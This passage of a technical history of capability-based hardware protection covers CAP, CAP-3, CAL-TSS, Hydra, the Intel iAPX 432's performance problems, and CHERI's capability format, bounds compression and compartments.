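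This is good evidence that the number of crossings stayed manageable, but it does not show the full overhead of CAP's protection. Cook's paper gives no running times for the two programs, so 0.7 seconds could be a large or a small share of the total. The figures also leave out the time the microprogram spent following chains of capabilities after a failed search. Cook acknowledged that this was a limited experiment on a single system.

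### What the designers concluded

In the last chapter of their 1979 book, Wilkes and Needham say their main regret about CAP was its tree of processes. In 1970, designers of large time-sharing systems generally agreed that users should be able to divide up their own share of the machine. The teacher of a programming course, for example, might allocate computer time and memory to the students. CAP's designers therefore let any process act as coordinator for others. They expected to need one or two levels below the main system, but "considerations of elegance and generality" led them to allow any number.

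In practice, CAP used only two levels in total, the Master Coordinator and the processes directly below it. One difficulty was giving processes further down efficient access to the filing system. A worse one was that enter capabilities stopped protecting anything once a process passed them down the tree. Suppose a protected procedure has a confidential table and will give callers only statistical summaries of it. A user who holds an enter capability for the procedure could attack it like this:

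1. The user writes a program that acts as a coordinator, which anyone may do, and passes the enter capability to a subprocess.
2. The subprocess calls the procedure over and over, asking for perfectly legitimate summaries.
3. Sooner or later, an interrupt arrives while the procedure is running. The machine saves the contents of the registers so that the subprocess can resume later.
4. It saves them in memory that the coordinator can read. The user's program looks through them for part of the table or a way to reach it.

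Wilkes and Needham wrote that an attacker would be "groping in the dark", and they worried more about what an error might do with the leaked information. They still judged the problem fatal to the hierarchy, though they saw a remedy in storing the state of interrupted processes centrally. Only two years earlier, Needham and Walker had counted it as a merit of CAP that users could build subsystems with the same protection facilities that the system's designers had.

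Every capability had to support the tree, even though nobody used it, so a reference from an ordinary user process could need four extra reads. A capability was only an index into one process's resource list, so a program could not simply copy it to another process, where the same index would mean something else. CAP's capabilities therefore lacked the context-independence that Levy lists among the defining properties of capabilities.

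Small segments also caused trouble. CAP moved whole segments between disk and memory, and finding room for them was hard because they ranged from a few words to 32K words. To reduce the number of segments, the designers sometimes carved small ones out of a larger one, which complicated the software that reclaimed unused capabilities. They also put information that logically belonged in two segments into one. They had hoped to buy a very large memory, but none became available at a price they could afford. Much of this problem therefore came from the memory of the 1970s, unlike the trouble with the process tree, which came from the design.

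Protected procedures worked better than the designers had expected. They had planned to divide the operating system wherever it needed protection, but programmers came to use protected procedures as the natural unit for all code. One procedure just took an error number and returned a description of the error. Each procedure was a separate program with an explicit list of what it could reach, so programmers could recompile it without touching the rest, or move it into its own process with only a small change to the code that called it. When something corrupted a data structure, they only had to examine the procedures that had capabilities for it. Wilkes and Needham report that the filing system very rarely needed an expert to repair it, and that when it did, the usual cause was a disk fault. This evidence all comes from the people who built the system, and nobody built a comparable system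 without capabilities to test their claims against.

CAP was designed to run without a privileged mode, though Wilkes and Needham concede that the microprogram might be said to play the part of a kernel. Some software was also very powerful. The procedure ECPROC, through which processes requested the Master Coordinator's services, could write to capability segments as if they contained data, and so could create capabilities. Needham and Walker call it "very highly privileged indeed". But its power came from particular capabilities, which the designers could withhold from the procedures around it. For example, the procedure that assembled other protected procedures had to pass its results to more privileged code to finish the job.

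### Cook's audit of privileges

The hardware could enforce narrow privileges, but people still had to decide which privileges each procedure should have. In a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of a protection system*, Cook (1978) developed a measure of protection and applied it to CAP's operating system. According to Wilkes and Needham, Cook found "a good deal of overprivilege", meaning that procedures held rights they did not need.

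SINMAN, the procedure that kept track of all permanent objects on the disk and issued capabilities for them, began as a simple program. Over time, the programmers added facilities without anyone fully appreciating the effect, and they never properly separated the rights to use different facilities. By the time they understood this, all the programs that relied on SINMAN were working, and the team had little incentive to change them. Wilkes and Needham thought this was "perhaps, a pity", because separating the rights would have made the system more rugged.

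The G segment also gave many programs capabilities they did not need, because every procedure in a process received the same global ones. None of these could damage the system, but one revealed the current user's name, so a dishonest system programmer could have written a utility that treated a particular person differently. Wilkes and Needham said they would rely less on the G segment in a new version.

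The team was generally careful with privilege. In the most basic parts of the system, it had separated the right to create a capability from the right to modify one, although misuse of either seemed about equally dangerous. The excess privilege built up in a program that kept growing after its original design, and it caused no failures that would have forced anyone to remove it.

### Herbert's redesign

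Andrew Herbert, a research student of Needham's, designed a replacement for CAP's protection system that ran on the same hardware with a new microprogram. Herbert (1978), in *A Microprogrammed Operating System Kernel*, explains why protection belonged in a microprogram. With a kernel written as ordinary software, even a trivial change to the protection registers requires a kernel call, which may have to save the state of the running process and check the arguments. This tempts designers to move more and more into the kernel to reduce the number of calls. A microprogram can make many of the same checks while carrying out an instruction. However, microprograms were harder to write, and programmers often had to debug them with little more than the machine's lights and switches.

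The new design, CAP-3, replaced the chain of resource lists with one central table, the map. Every capability for an object referred to the same entry in the map, whichever process held it, so processes could pass capabilities to each other freely. CAP-3 also dropped the tree of processes. Each process had a single protection domain, and programs crossed from one domain to another by sending messages.

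CAP-3 could also seal capabilities. A program can hold a sealed capability and pass it on, but cannot use it until an authorised party unseals it. Suppose a stream of characters is implemented as a segment of memory. The program that manages streams seals its capability for the segment inside a map entry of type "stream" and gives users a capability for that entry. Users can pass this capability on, but only a program with the right to unseal streams can access the segment. On the original CAP, the stream would have needed its own protected procedure. A similar kind of map entry let an owner withdraw access later, which the original CAP could do only with considerable overhead.

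In a paper that Wilkes and Needham reprinted in their book, Herbert gives rough timings as multiples of the time needed to load a word from memory. On the original CAP, a protected procedure call took about 50 units and a message between processes took several thousand. On CAP-3, a message took between 100 and 200, and operations such as sealing took about 20. Messages had become much faster, but they still took two to four times as long as the original CAP's protected procedure calls, which they were meant to match. The new microprogram had so far run only test programs, and Herbert thought the major test would be supporting a whole operating system.

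## Capabilities for every kind of object in CAL-TSS, Hydra and the Intel iAPX 432

CAP's hardware recognised capabilities only for segments and protected procedures, and left every other kind of object to software. Groups at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Intel wanted one mechanism for all objects. A program would keep its capabilities for files, processes and mailboxes in the same kind of list as its capabilities for memory, and programmers could add new types of object that worked like the built-in ones.

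### CAL-TSS

Berkeley's CAL-TSS ran on a Control Data 6400, a large commercial computer with no capability hardware. The machine's registers confined the running program to one block of main memory and one block of a larger store called extended core. Software provided all other protection. *Reflections on an Operating System Design* (Lampson and Sturgis, 1976) describes a kernel with eight types of object, including files, processes, C-lists (lists of capabilities) and event channels (for signals between processes), and about 100 operations on them. Only the kernel could alter a C-list.

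Each capability had a type, a set of rights and a value. For most kernel objects, the value contained an index into a master table and a number that no other object would ever have. The table entry gave the object's current location and repeated the number. If somebody deleted a file and the kernel reused its table entry, the kernel would reject any old capability for the file because the numbers no longer matched.

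One of the eight types was "type" itself. A program with a capability for a type could create new capabilities of that type, each containing a value the program chose. Suppose an accounting program creates capabilities of type "account", with the account number as the value, and gives one to each customer. A customer's program can store its capability and present it later, but cannot change the number, so the accounting program can rely on the number.

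Five people began the design in June 1968. About a dozen worked on the system over its life, for a total of some 20 person-years, and apart from one part-time adviser, none of them had worked on an operating system before. They had hoped to serve 200 people at once doing simple interactive work. By the end, the system could support about 15, and in November 1971 the money ran out. Lampson and Sturgis give three reasons why it was never efficient or usable enough for Berkeley's computer centre to put into service:

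- Too many of its ideas were new. Most of them worked, but a few slowed down development or hurt performance. Other large systems with many new ideas had needed two or three attempts at many of their parts, and the team had no time for that.
- The project's managers were inexperienced. They often put effort into things that looked interesting rather than things the system needed, and when a major flaw in the design came to light, they sometimes went ahead anyway.
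- The team did not realise that a kernel is not an operating system, and so badly underestimated the work of making the system usable by ordinary programmers.

Lampson and Sturgis call capabilities "very successful", with one exception, the disk. The kernel treated the disk as an ordinary input-output device and could not guarantee that bits stored there would remain unchanged. Software outside the kernel could write a description of a C-list to disk, but rebuilding the C-list would have required a way to turn arbitrary bits into capabilities. The kernel could not offer that without giving up its own protection.

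As a result, files and directories could move to disk, but C-lists, processes and most other kernel objects had to stay in extended core, where they took up much more space than the designers had expected. A shortage of this space, rather than of processor time, limited the system to 15 users. Capabilities therefore probably contributed to the failure, though extended core also had to hold other things, such as every file page that a program had mapped into its memory, whether or not the program was using it. By 1976, Lampson and Sturgis had worked out a remedy that let the outer software create capabilities, but only for objects that the kernel had made on its behalf.

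The system was also slow. Every kernel operation took at least 250 microseconds, and a program that simply read a disk file at full speed spent about half its time on operations that sent signals or moved small blocks of data. Lampson and Sturgis thought that handling the most common operations specially could have made them about twice as fast, but that the only real solution was hardware support. The kernel was reliable, however. Of the 18 crashes in the last three months, software outside the kernel caused 14 and the hardware probably caused three.

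### Types and amplification in Hydra

Lampson and Sturgis suspected that Hydra's developers had made the same mistake about kernels. William Wulf and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon began Hydra in 1971 as an operating system for C.mmp, a machine that connected up to 16 largely standard PDP-11 minicomputers to a shared memory. The PDP-11 had no capability hardware, so Hydra's kernel enforced the rules in software.

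Hydra gave every object a 64-bit name and never reused a name. If the system created 100 objects every millisecond, the names would last about 5.8 million years, a calculation that *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* leaves to the reader.

Hydra's main contribution was a way to let programmers define protected types of their own. Take Mailbox10 from the access matrix, to which Fred may send messages and from which Sandy may also receive them. Fred must not be able to write directly to the memory that holds the messages, or he could alter other people's. But the procedure that delivers his message has to write there, and on most capability systems nobody can add rights to a capability, only remove them. Hydra made a controlled exception, called rights amplification:

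1. A programmer defines a type, "mailbox", and writes procedures to create a mailbox, send a message and receive one. Together these procedures are the type manager.
2. The manager creates Mailbox10 and gives Sandy a capability for it. The capability carries two rights that apply only to mailboxes, send and receive, but no right to read or write the mailbox's memory.
3. Sandy gives Fred a copy with only the send right.
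4. Fred's program uses an operation named TYPECALL on this capability. Hydra finds the object's type and calls its manager, so Fred doesn't need a separate capability for the manager.
5. Hydra builds a new protection domain for the call. It contains the manager's own capabilities and the one that Fred supplied.
6. The manager checks for the send right. It then uses a private capability, which lets it amplify any capability for a mailbox, to add the right to write, and it stores Fred's message.

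Fred's own copy still has only the send right after the call. The private capability works only on mailboxes, so a badly written mail program cannot use it to break into a file directory. CAP achieved much the same protection by giving each directory its own instance of the directory manager, whereas amplification allowed one manager to handle every object of its type.

Hydra normally built a new domain for each call, which took time. CAL-TSS kept its domains between calls, and Lampson and Sturgis report that it switched domains considerably faster than Hydra.

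It was also hard to decide when to delete long-lived objects. Anyone with a capability could pass on a copy, so often nobody knew whether an object was still in use. The system could count the capabilities for each object and delete the object when the count reached zero, but if two objects contain capabilities for each other, their counts stay above zero even when no user can reach them. Systems like Hydra therefore needed a garbage collector, a program that starts from the users' directories, follows every capability it finds, and deletes whatever it has not reached. Garbage collection was harder on StarOS, which ran on a machine with many linked processors. The collector had to avoid deleting anything those processors were using, even if some were out of contact while it ran.

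### Objects in hardware on the iAPX 432

Intel set out in 1975 to implement a system much like Hydra in silicon, as Levy recounts in another chapter, *The Intel iAPX 432*. Programmers were to write for it in Ada, a high-level language. Intel's 1981 data sheet, *iAPX 43201 iAPX 43202 VLSI General Data Processor*, called the product a "Micromainframe" and said that its objects would make large software systems cheaper and more reliable. The main processor needed two chips, with more than 160,000 components in total, and a third chip handled input and output. The design and layout took more than 100 person-years.

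Everything on the 432 was an object, including the processors. The object for each processor contained a queue of process objects, and the hardware itself scheduled them. Capabilities, which Intel called access descriptors, were 32 bits long and consisted of two 12-bit indices and some access rights. To read one byte, the processor did the following:

1. It fetched the capability from the program's memory.
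2. It used the first index to find an entry in a central directory, which gave the location of one of up to 4,096 object tables.
3. It used the second index to find a 16-byte entry in that table, which gave the object's type, location and size.
4. It checked the rights and the size, and read the byte.

Accessing a single byte could therefore take four memory references. Small caches on the chip stored recent lookups, and Levy judged that, apart from fetching the capability, the overhead was about the same as for virtual memory on a conventional machine.

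The 432 also had an instruction for amplifying rights, and anyone could write a type manager using the same facilities as the operating system's own managers. A program called a procedure with the CALL instruction, which set up a new context object containing the procedure's working data and the capabilities from which it could reach everything else. The processor set up a new context on every call, even between procedures in the same module that had nearly the same rights.

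When a procedure returned, the system destroyed its temporary objects and soon reused their table entries. A leftover capability for one of them would have given access to an unrelated object. To prevent this, the processor recorded the call depth at which each object was created, and it refused to store a capability in any segment that might outlast the object. Programs could share long-lived objects, but those came from a separate pool of memory that needed garbage collection.

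By 1983, universities and customers had just over 100 iAPX 432 systems, a tiny number for a microprocessor. Levy attributes this partly to Intel marketing the system before its hardware and software were ready.

### Why the 432 was slow

The 432 arrived years late and ran more slowly than the 8086, a simpler processor that Intel had designed as a stopgap, according to *The complex history of the Intel i960 RISC processor* (2023). In 1982, Paul Hansen and colleagues at Berkeley timed the 432 on four small programs: a string search, a prime number finder, a packing puzzle solver, and the Ackermann function, which mainly tests procedure calls. Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues (1985), in *Instruction Sets and Beyond*, cite the results as showing that the 432 took 10 to 20 times as long as a VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer.

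Intel's *iAPX 186, 286 Benchmark Report* (1982) reprinted Berkeley's times for other processors and added some for Intel's newer ones, but it left out the 432's. These are the times in seconds for the two longest programs, written in Pascal:

| Processor | Puzzle | Ackermann |
|---|---|---|
| VAX-11/780 | 11.9 | 7.8 |
| Motorola 68000, 8 MHz | 32.5 | 11.5 |
| Intel 8086, 5 MHz | 44.0 | 11.1 |
| Intel 80286, 8 MHz | 9.2 | 2.2 |

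If the 432 took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX, it would have needed two to four minutes for the puzzle. Intel's 80286 ran both programs faster than the VAX, but Intel ran it in a mode that turned off its memory protection.

It was tempting to blame the 432's objects and capabilities. Robert Colwell, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, tested that explanation by running small benchmarks on Intel's simulator, which recorded what the processor did in each clock cycle. Colwell and colleagues published some of the results in 1985. Colwell, Gehringer and Jensen added further estimates in a 1988 paper, which Smotherman, in *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*, summarises. The figures in this table overlap, so they cannot be added up:

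| Cause | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Ada compiler | 25% to 35% of throughput lost | Smotherman |
| Poor choices in the instruction set | 5% to 10% of throughput lost | Smotherman |
| Waiting for memory | 25% to 40% of processor time | Colwell and colleagues |
| Waiting for the instruction decoder | 3% of processor time | Colwell and colleagues |
| A protected context for every call | Dhrystone benchmark would run 20% faster with unprotected calls where appropriate | Colwell and colleagues |
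| The 432's style of object orientation | Two to three times slower, even after other improvements | Smotherman |

The compiler did almost no optimisation. It recalculated results the program already had, and it made needless changes to the set of objects the program could address. Cantrill (2008), in *Revisiting the Intel 432*, explains that the compiler gave every function its own environment, so every function call was a context switch. Some of the loss in the table's first row therefore came from protection, but a better compiler could have avoided that part.

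The long waits for memory had several causes. The 432 had no data cache and no general-purpose registers, so it had to fetch values from memory repeatedly. Its instructions could not contain constants other than 0 and 1, so even adding 5 to a number required fetching the 5 from memory. Addresses and data shared the same 16 pins and had to be sent one after the other, and Intel's development system connected the processor to memory through a slow bus designed for reliability.

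One of the two processor chips decoded instructions and the other executed them. Colwell and colleagues give no separate figure for how much this split slowed the processor. The 3% of time spent waiting for the decoder suggests that the effect was small, although they attribute that delay to the instruction format. Instructions could be from six to 321 bits long and start at any bit, so the decoder had to work through their parts in order. Colwell and colleagues expected the 3% to rise once Intel fixed the larger problems.

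That leaves the factor of two to three for object orientation. Even if capabilities and objects accounted for all of it, dividing Hansen's factor of 10 to 20 by it would still leave the 432 roughly three to ten times slower than the VAX for other reasons. This calculation is rough because the factor of two to three is an estimate for an improved 432 with data registers, wider buses and a cache for capabilities, not for the machine Hansen tested, and because the VAX was a much larger and more expensive computer.

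A two- or threefold slowdown is still large, and it seems to conflict with Colwell's statement, in a 1995 online discussion reproduced by Smotherman, that the slowness "was not intrinsic" to the design philosophy. Both can be true if most of the overhead came from the 432's particular way of using objects, such as creating a new context for every call. A popular explanation, given by the computer designer Gordon Bell, was that the address cache had only four entries and required a long walk through tables whenever it lacked the right one. Colwell never saw that effect in his simulations.

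Cantrill accepts Colwell's measurements but draws a different conclusion. Colwell, Gehringer and Jensen blamed the poor performance mostly on "artifacts" of the implementation rather than on the concepts behind it. Cantrill replies that the concepts caused the artifacts, because the object model used chip area that would otherwise have gone to caches and registers. Colwell wrote in 1995 that there was no evidence Intel had cut down the address cache to save space, but this doesn't explain the missing data cache and registers. Since the processor already filled two chips, Cantrill is probably right that objects crowded out other features. But this constraint of chips around 1980 weakened as later chips had room for more components.

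A recent test supports Colwell on the compiler. Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026) reports that an engineer who goes by MarkTheQuasiEngineer built a computer around a surviving 432 and programmed it to calculate 2,048 digits of pi. An 8086 running the same algorithm took 2.5 times as long. The 432's code was handwritten, which avoided the Ada compiler's inefficiencies, and the processor still checked each memory reference against the object's bounds. However, the whole program ran in a single context, as its author pointed out in a comment on the article, so the test did not measure how long the 432 takes to move between contexts.

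### Checking references and crossing domains

In 1984, before Colwell's results came out, Levy's *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* concluded that there was "probably no inherent reason" why a capability system should perform worse than a conventional one. Levy blamed the slowness of early systems on quirks of their designs and on hardware that did not suit the task.

The evidence mostly supports this for ordinary memory references. The 432's weak compiler and lack of registers slowed it far more than anyone has shown that checking bounds and rights did.

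Domain crossings are a different matter. These are the times that the early systems took:

| System | Operation | Microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| CAL-TSS | Any kernel operation | At least 250 |
| CAL-TSS | Switch to another domain | More than a minimal kernel operation |
| CAP | Protected procedure call and return | 240 |
| iAPX 432, early prototypes | CALL | 300 |
| iAPX 432, by 1984 | CALL | Under 100 |

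The machines ran at different speeds, so the table cannot show which design was best, but it does show that a single design could be made much faster. Intel cut the time for a CALL by more than two-thirds, mainly by preparing context objects in advance instead of allocating memory for one on each call. Hardware could also speed up communication between domains. Colwell and colleagues cite a study by Cox and others that found the 432 sent messages between processes much faster than equivalent software did.

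Even so, each domain crossing had to establish a new set of accessible objects, which an ordinary procedure call does not. Levy lists this among the drawbacks of capabilities and warns that it could push programmers into "a programming style contrary to that intended", with a few large domains instead of many small ones. A commenter on Hackaday's article, who reports having worked at Intel during the 432's development, goes further and says that the overhead of crossings made general-purpose machines of this kind commercially unviable. The same commenter describes leading the development of a successful transaction system on a Honeywell mainframe with protection domains, and limiting the overhead by choosing the domain boundaries by hand. The recollection is anonymous, but it fits the measurements from CAP, where the overhead stayed modest because programs crossed domains only when they needed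 to.

Programmers on CAP could choose between protected and ordinary calls, but those on the 432 had only protected calls. Capabilities do not require this, and much of the 432's reputation for slowness came from the decision to switch protection domains even on calls that had nothing to protect.

However, the evidence has a large gap. Intel designed the 432 for big Ada systems with many processes and processors, but its simulator was too unwieldy for programs of that size, so Colwell and colleagues measured small ones. Their measurements therefore leave out the benefit of the work that the 432's hardware took over from the operating system. Nobody built a capability-free 432 for comparison, either. Colwell remarked in 1995 that computer architects never get to build the same machine both ways, and that the 432 had cost Intel hundreds of millions of dollars.

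## CHERI and the capability as a pointer

CHERI's hardware deals mainly with pointers, whereas Intel's 432 had hardware for processes, messages and typed objects. A CHERI program can use a capability where a C program would ordinarily use a plain address. The capability contains the address and limits on the memory it can reach and the operations it allows. CHERI stands for Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions. RISC is a style of processor design that favours simple instructions, and is used by Arm, MIPS and RISC-V.

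### Capabilities on top of virtual memory

CAP, the System 250 and the 432 each replaced the ordinary way of addressing memory, but CHERI keeps it. The memory management unit still translates a program's virtual addresses into physical ones and isolates programs from one another. Capabilities work within a single program's address space. When a program uses one, the processor checks it and works out a virtual address, which the memory management unit then translates as usual.

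A CHERI capability contains a virtual address, whereas the Magic Number Machine's contained a physical one. If the operating system moves a page to another part of physical memory, it updates the page table and doesn't have to change the capabilities. This makes it easy to move memory, which was laborious on the Magic Number Machine and required a central table on the System 250.

CHERI needs no object table because each capability contains its own bounds and permissions. Watson, Chisnall and colleagues (2024) point out in *CHERI* that the processor can therefore check a capability while calculating the address. The drawback is that CHERI has no central entry that can be deleted to revoke a capability.

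CHERI also removes a hazard in CAP's addressing. CAP programs did arithmetic on addresses such as 4/3/26 as if they were ordinary numbers. If the last part overflowed its 16 bits, the address referred to a different capability, possibly a valid one. *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions* (Watson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), the design's full specification, says this violates the principle of intentional use, which is that a program with several rights should state explicitly which one it is using. Tymshare's compiler could not do this. A CHERI instruction names the register that holds the capability, and arithmetic on the offset cannot select a different capability.

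By Levy's definition, CHERI's capabilities are weaker than the older kind in one respect, because they are not fully context-independent. A capability for virtual address 5,000 can refer to different memory in different processes, so the operating system has to be careful about passing capabilities between them. CHERI also keeps a privileged mode, in which the kernel can still rewrite the page tables and so change which physical memory a capability leads to. However, the most sensitive privileged operations also require a permission bit in the capability for the running code, so a kernel can deny those operations to parts of its own code.

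### Where the design came from

Peter Neumann had worked at SRI in the 1970s on the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), which remained a design study. Its designers specified hardware and software together, layer by layer, in one formal language. Every operation required a tagged capability, whose identifier the system would never reuse. Programmers could define new types of object, which the hardware would help enforce.

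At Cambridge, Robert Watson had worked on Capsicum, which added capabilities to the FreeBSD operating system in software. Unix programs refer to open files by small numbers called file descriptors. Capsicum let a program attach limited rights to these and then give up its other ways of reaching files. Because Capsicum extended the Unix interface instead of replacing it, developers could convert one program at a time, and the Capsicum team did this with several FreeBSD utilities and Google's Chromium browser. CHERI applies the same approach to an instruction set. Capsicum also created demand for smaller compartments than separate processes could efficiently provide, which was another reason to try hardware.

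In the 1990s, MIT's experimental M-Machine used guarded pointers, which held an address, a permission code and a segment length in a tagged 64-bit word. The length needed few bits because every segment's size had to be a power of two, but an object slightly larger than a power of two therefore needed a segment almost twice its size.

Watson and colleagues also credit conversations with David Wheeler, who designed CAP's hardware, and with Paul Karger, who co-wrote a 1974 report on ways to break the security of Multics. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the work through a programme named CRASH. Cambridge and SRI submitted their proposal in July 2010 and began work that October. The programme's full title referred to "clean-slate" designs, but the CHERI team put much of its effort into running existing software.

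Most of that software was in C, and capabilities did not suit C at first. In the early prototypes, a capability had a start and a length but no current position, and a program could only shrink it. C programs often move a pointer forward through an array and then back, but moving a capability forward gave up the memory behind it, so it could not move back. In 2014 the team adopted the fat pointer from research on safer versions of C. A fat pointer stores its position separately from its bounds, so the position can move while the bounds stay fixed. The processor checks the position against the bounds only when the program uses the pointer to access memory.

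### The 128-bit format

On a 64-bit processor, a CHERI capability is 128 bits long, twice the size of an ordinary pointer. This is the layout in the 2023 specification; Morello's differs slightly.

| Field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 64 | Where the pointer currently points |
| Bounds | 27 | The range of memory it can access, in compressed form |
| Object type | 18 | Whether the capability is sealed and, if so, with which type |
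| Permissions | 16 | Twelve that the hardware enforces, such as loading, storing and executing, and four that software can define |
| Flag | 1 | Depends on the instruction set |
| Spare | 2 | None |

A tag bit outside the capability's 128 bits records whether the capability is valid. As on the System/38, a program can read a capability's bits as ordinary data but cannot set the tag by writing them, and a valid capability must start at an address that is a multiple of 16 bytes. Registers also have tags, so a routine can copy a block of memory without knowing which parts are capabilities.

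A CHERI capability has separate permissions for loading or storing data and for loading or storing other capabilities. A program can therefore share a buffer that lets other code pass numbers and text but not capabilities.

### Validity and monotonicity

When the processor starts up, every tag in memory is 0, and a few registers contain capabilities for the whole address space. All other capabilities derive from these. The firmware passes capabilities to the operating system, which passes narrower ones to each program, and the program's memory allocator narrows them again for each object. Two rules apply at every step:

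- **Provenance validity.** A program can make a valid capability only from another valid capability, using an instruction meant for that purpose.
- **Monotonicity.** The new capability cannot have wider bounds or more permissions than the one it came from.

As a result, code cannot add to the set of capabilities it can reach, whatever instructions it runs, until control passes to another protection domain. The researchers have proved this for formal models of the MIPS and Morello versions of CHERI.

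The processor clears a capability's tag in several situations:

- A program writes ordinary data over any part of the capability in memory.
- A program loads the capability through another one that does not permit loading capabilities.
- An instruction tries to widen the bounds, add a permission or alter a sealed capability.
- Arithmetic moves the address so far outside the bounds that the compressed format can no longer represent them.

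When a tag is cleared, the program keeps running, and the processor raises an exception only if the program later tries to use the pointer. Overwriting a pointer has to work this way because programs constantly reuse memory that once contained pointers. Attempts to widen a pointer's bounds originally raised an exception at once, but the 2023 specification adopted Morello's practice of clearing the tag instead. In their 2019 introduction, Watson and colleagues explain that most Arm instructions avoid exceptions that depend on the data, which makes it easier for a processor to execute instructions out of order.

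### An overflow that ends in a trap

This C function copies a name into a 16-byte buffer without checking its length:

```c
void greet(const char *input) {
    char name[16];
    int i = 0;
    do {
        name[i] = input[i];
    } while (input[i++] != 0);
    puts(name);
}
```

Suppose a compiler has turned every pointer into a capability. The buffer occupies addresses 1008 to 1023, and the return address, now a 16-byte capability, occupies 1024 to 1039. Someone enters a 24-character name.

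1. The function starts with a capability for the stack. The compiler has added an instruction that derives a narrower capability for `name`, with a lower bound of 1008 and an upper bound of 1024. The upper bound is the first address out of reach.
2. Each time around the loop, the program stores one byte through this capability, at offset `i`.
3. For each store, the processor checks that the tag is set, that the capability is unsealed and permits storing, and that the byte is within the bounds. The first 16 bytes pass.
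4. When `i` reaches 16, the address is 1024, which is out of bounds. The processor raises an exception and does not store the byte.
5. The exception passes control to the kernel, which will normally stop the program.

An attacker can still use the bug to crash the program, but not to choose which code runs next. This protection required no changes to the function's source code.

Even if the compiler had not narrowed the stack's capability, the tag on the return capability would have stopped the attack, as on the System/38.

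### Compressing the bounds

A pointer's current address and two bounds take 192 bits when stored in full. The early prototypes stored them this way in 256-bit capabilities, which made every pointer four times its normal size. By 2015, the team had a prototype that used 128-bit capabilities.

The compression works because the three addresses are usually close together, so their leading digits are the same. Page ranges in a bibliography are often shortened the same way, with 1204–1237 written as 1204–37.

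Suppose a program requests 1,000 bytes and receives addresses 119,691 to 120,690, so the upper bound is 120,691. Its pointer is at 119,700.

1. The format keeps the last 14 binary digits of each bound, which is the remainder after dividing by 16,384. The remainders are 5,003 and 6,003.
2. To recover the bounds, the processor sets the last 14 digits of the current address to zero, which gives 114,688.
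3. It adds the remainders and gets 119,691 and 120,691, the exact bounds.

If the object spans a multiple of 16,384, the processor corrects the result by adding or subtracting 16,384. The format also omits the top two bits of the upper remainder. The processor can reconstruct them from the lower remainder because this version of the format is only for objects shorter than 4,096 bytes. Bounds for such objects are always exact.

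**A large allocation.** Now suppose the program requests 1,000,000 bytes. Fourteen digits cannot cover that range one byte at a time, so the format drops the lowest digits and records how many it has dropped, much as scientific notation does. If the highest binary digit of the length stands for 2^*m*, with *m* at least 12, the exponent is *E* = *m* − 12. Both bounds must then be multiples of 2^(*E* + 3). (A length just below a power of two may round up to it and need the next exponent.)

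One million lies between 2^19 and 2^20, so *E* is 7 and the bounds must be multiples of 2^10, or 1,024. The allocator chooses a starting address that is a multiple of 1,024 and rounds the length up to 1,000,448. The program can overrun its request by up to 448 bytes without a trap, but those bytes are padding and belong to no other object.

| Length requested | Bounds must be multiples of |
|---|---|
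| Under 4,096 bytes | 1 byte |
| 4,096 bytes | 8 bytes |
| 10,000 bytes | 16 bytes |
| 1,000,000 bytes | 1,024 bytes |
| 1 gigabyte (2^30 bytes) | 2 megabytes (2^21 bytes) |

The formula implies that rounding up the length adds at most 1/512 of it, or about 0.2%. CHERI also has instructions that compute the alignment and length an allocator should use.

Rounding is riskier when a program requests a capability for part of a large object, because the neighbouring bytes are not padding. Suppose it requests 10,000 bytes starting at address 500,003, in the middle of a video buffer. The nearest bounds the format can represent are 500,000 and 510,016, so the capability also covers three bytes before the requested region and 13 after it. A programmer who needs exact bounds has to arrange the data to suit the format.

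The format also has to allow for C programs that move a pointer outside an array and bring it back before using it. Many earlier compression schemes ruled this out. In CHERI's scheme, a pointer to a small object can move at least 2,048 bytes below its lower bound or 4,096 bytes above its upper bound before the processor clears the tag, and pointers to larger objects can move further.

### Sealed capabilities and compartments

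Developers isolate risky code by running it in a separate process, but processes share memory in whole pages, and the performance penalty grows with the number of processes. CHERI can instead divide a single process into compartments, each with only the capabilities it needs.

Monotonicity makes it hard to call from one compartment into another, since the caller can never gain the rights of the code it calls. Dennis and Van Horn's entry capabilities solved this problem, and CHERI solves it with sealed capabilities, which, like CAP-3's, are unusable until unsealed. Suppose a web browser relies on a library to decode images:

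1. A trusted part of the browser makes one capability for the library's code and another for its private data, and seals both with the same object type. To do this, it needs a further capability that authorises sealing with that type.
2. The rest of the browser receives the sealed pair. It cannot read the library's data or jump into the middle of its code.
3. To decode an image, the browser puts a capability for the compressed image and another for an output buffer in registers. It then uses an instruction named CInvoke on the sealed pair.
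4. The processor checks that the two object types match, unseals both capabilities, and jumps to the address in the code capability. Without the check on types, a caller could combine one compartment's code with another's data.
5. The library decodes the image and returns to the browser through another sealed capability.

If a malicious image exploits a bug in the library, the attacker gains the library's capabilities but cannot reach passwords elsewhere in the browser's memory. This holds only if the browser leaves no capabilities for that memory in the registers when it calls the library, because the library receives those too. CHERI leaves clearing the registers to software, and its designers expected most calls to go through a small trusted routine that does this.

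The 2014 version of the crossing instruction raised an exception and left most of the work to the kernel. A version introduced in 2017 simply jumps. The designers aimed for a fixed overhead close to that of a function call, however much memory the compartments shared. CHERI also has a simpler form, the sealed entry capability, which contains a single code address and unseals when a program jumps to it.

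CHERI's four software-defined permission bits can serve the same purpose as the access bits in CAP's directory capabilities. For example, two compartments could hold sealed capabilities for the same object, with one capability allowing only lookups.

Programmers have to decide where to divide a program into compartments and what access each one needs, because recompiling does not do this for them. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this can require significant changes to the code. Cook found that programmers on CAP tended to grant too much access, and CHERI's hardware cannot prevent that either.

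### Hybrid and pure-capability code

In pure-capability code, every pointer is a capability, including those the programmer never sees, such as return addresses. In hybrid code, only the pointers the programmer marks are capabilities, and the rest are ordinary 64-bit addresses.

The processor must check ordinary addresses too, or hybrid code could use them to bypass the capabilities. It keeps a default data capability in a special register and checks every load or store through an ordinary address against that capability's bounds and permissions. Another special register holds the program-counter capability, which limits where the processor can fetch instructions. If both capabilities cover the whole address space, an old program runs as before, with no new protection. If they are narrower, they confine the old program, or an old library inside a newer program, without recompilation.

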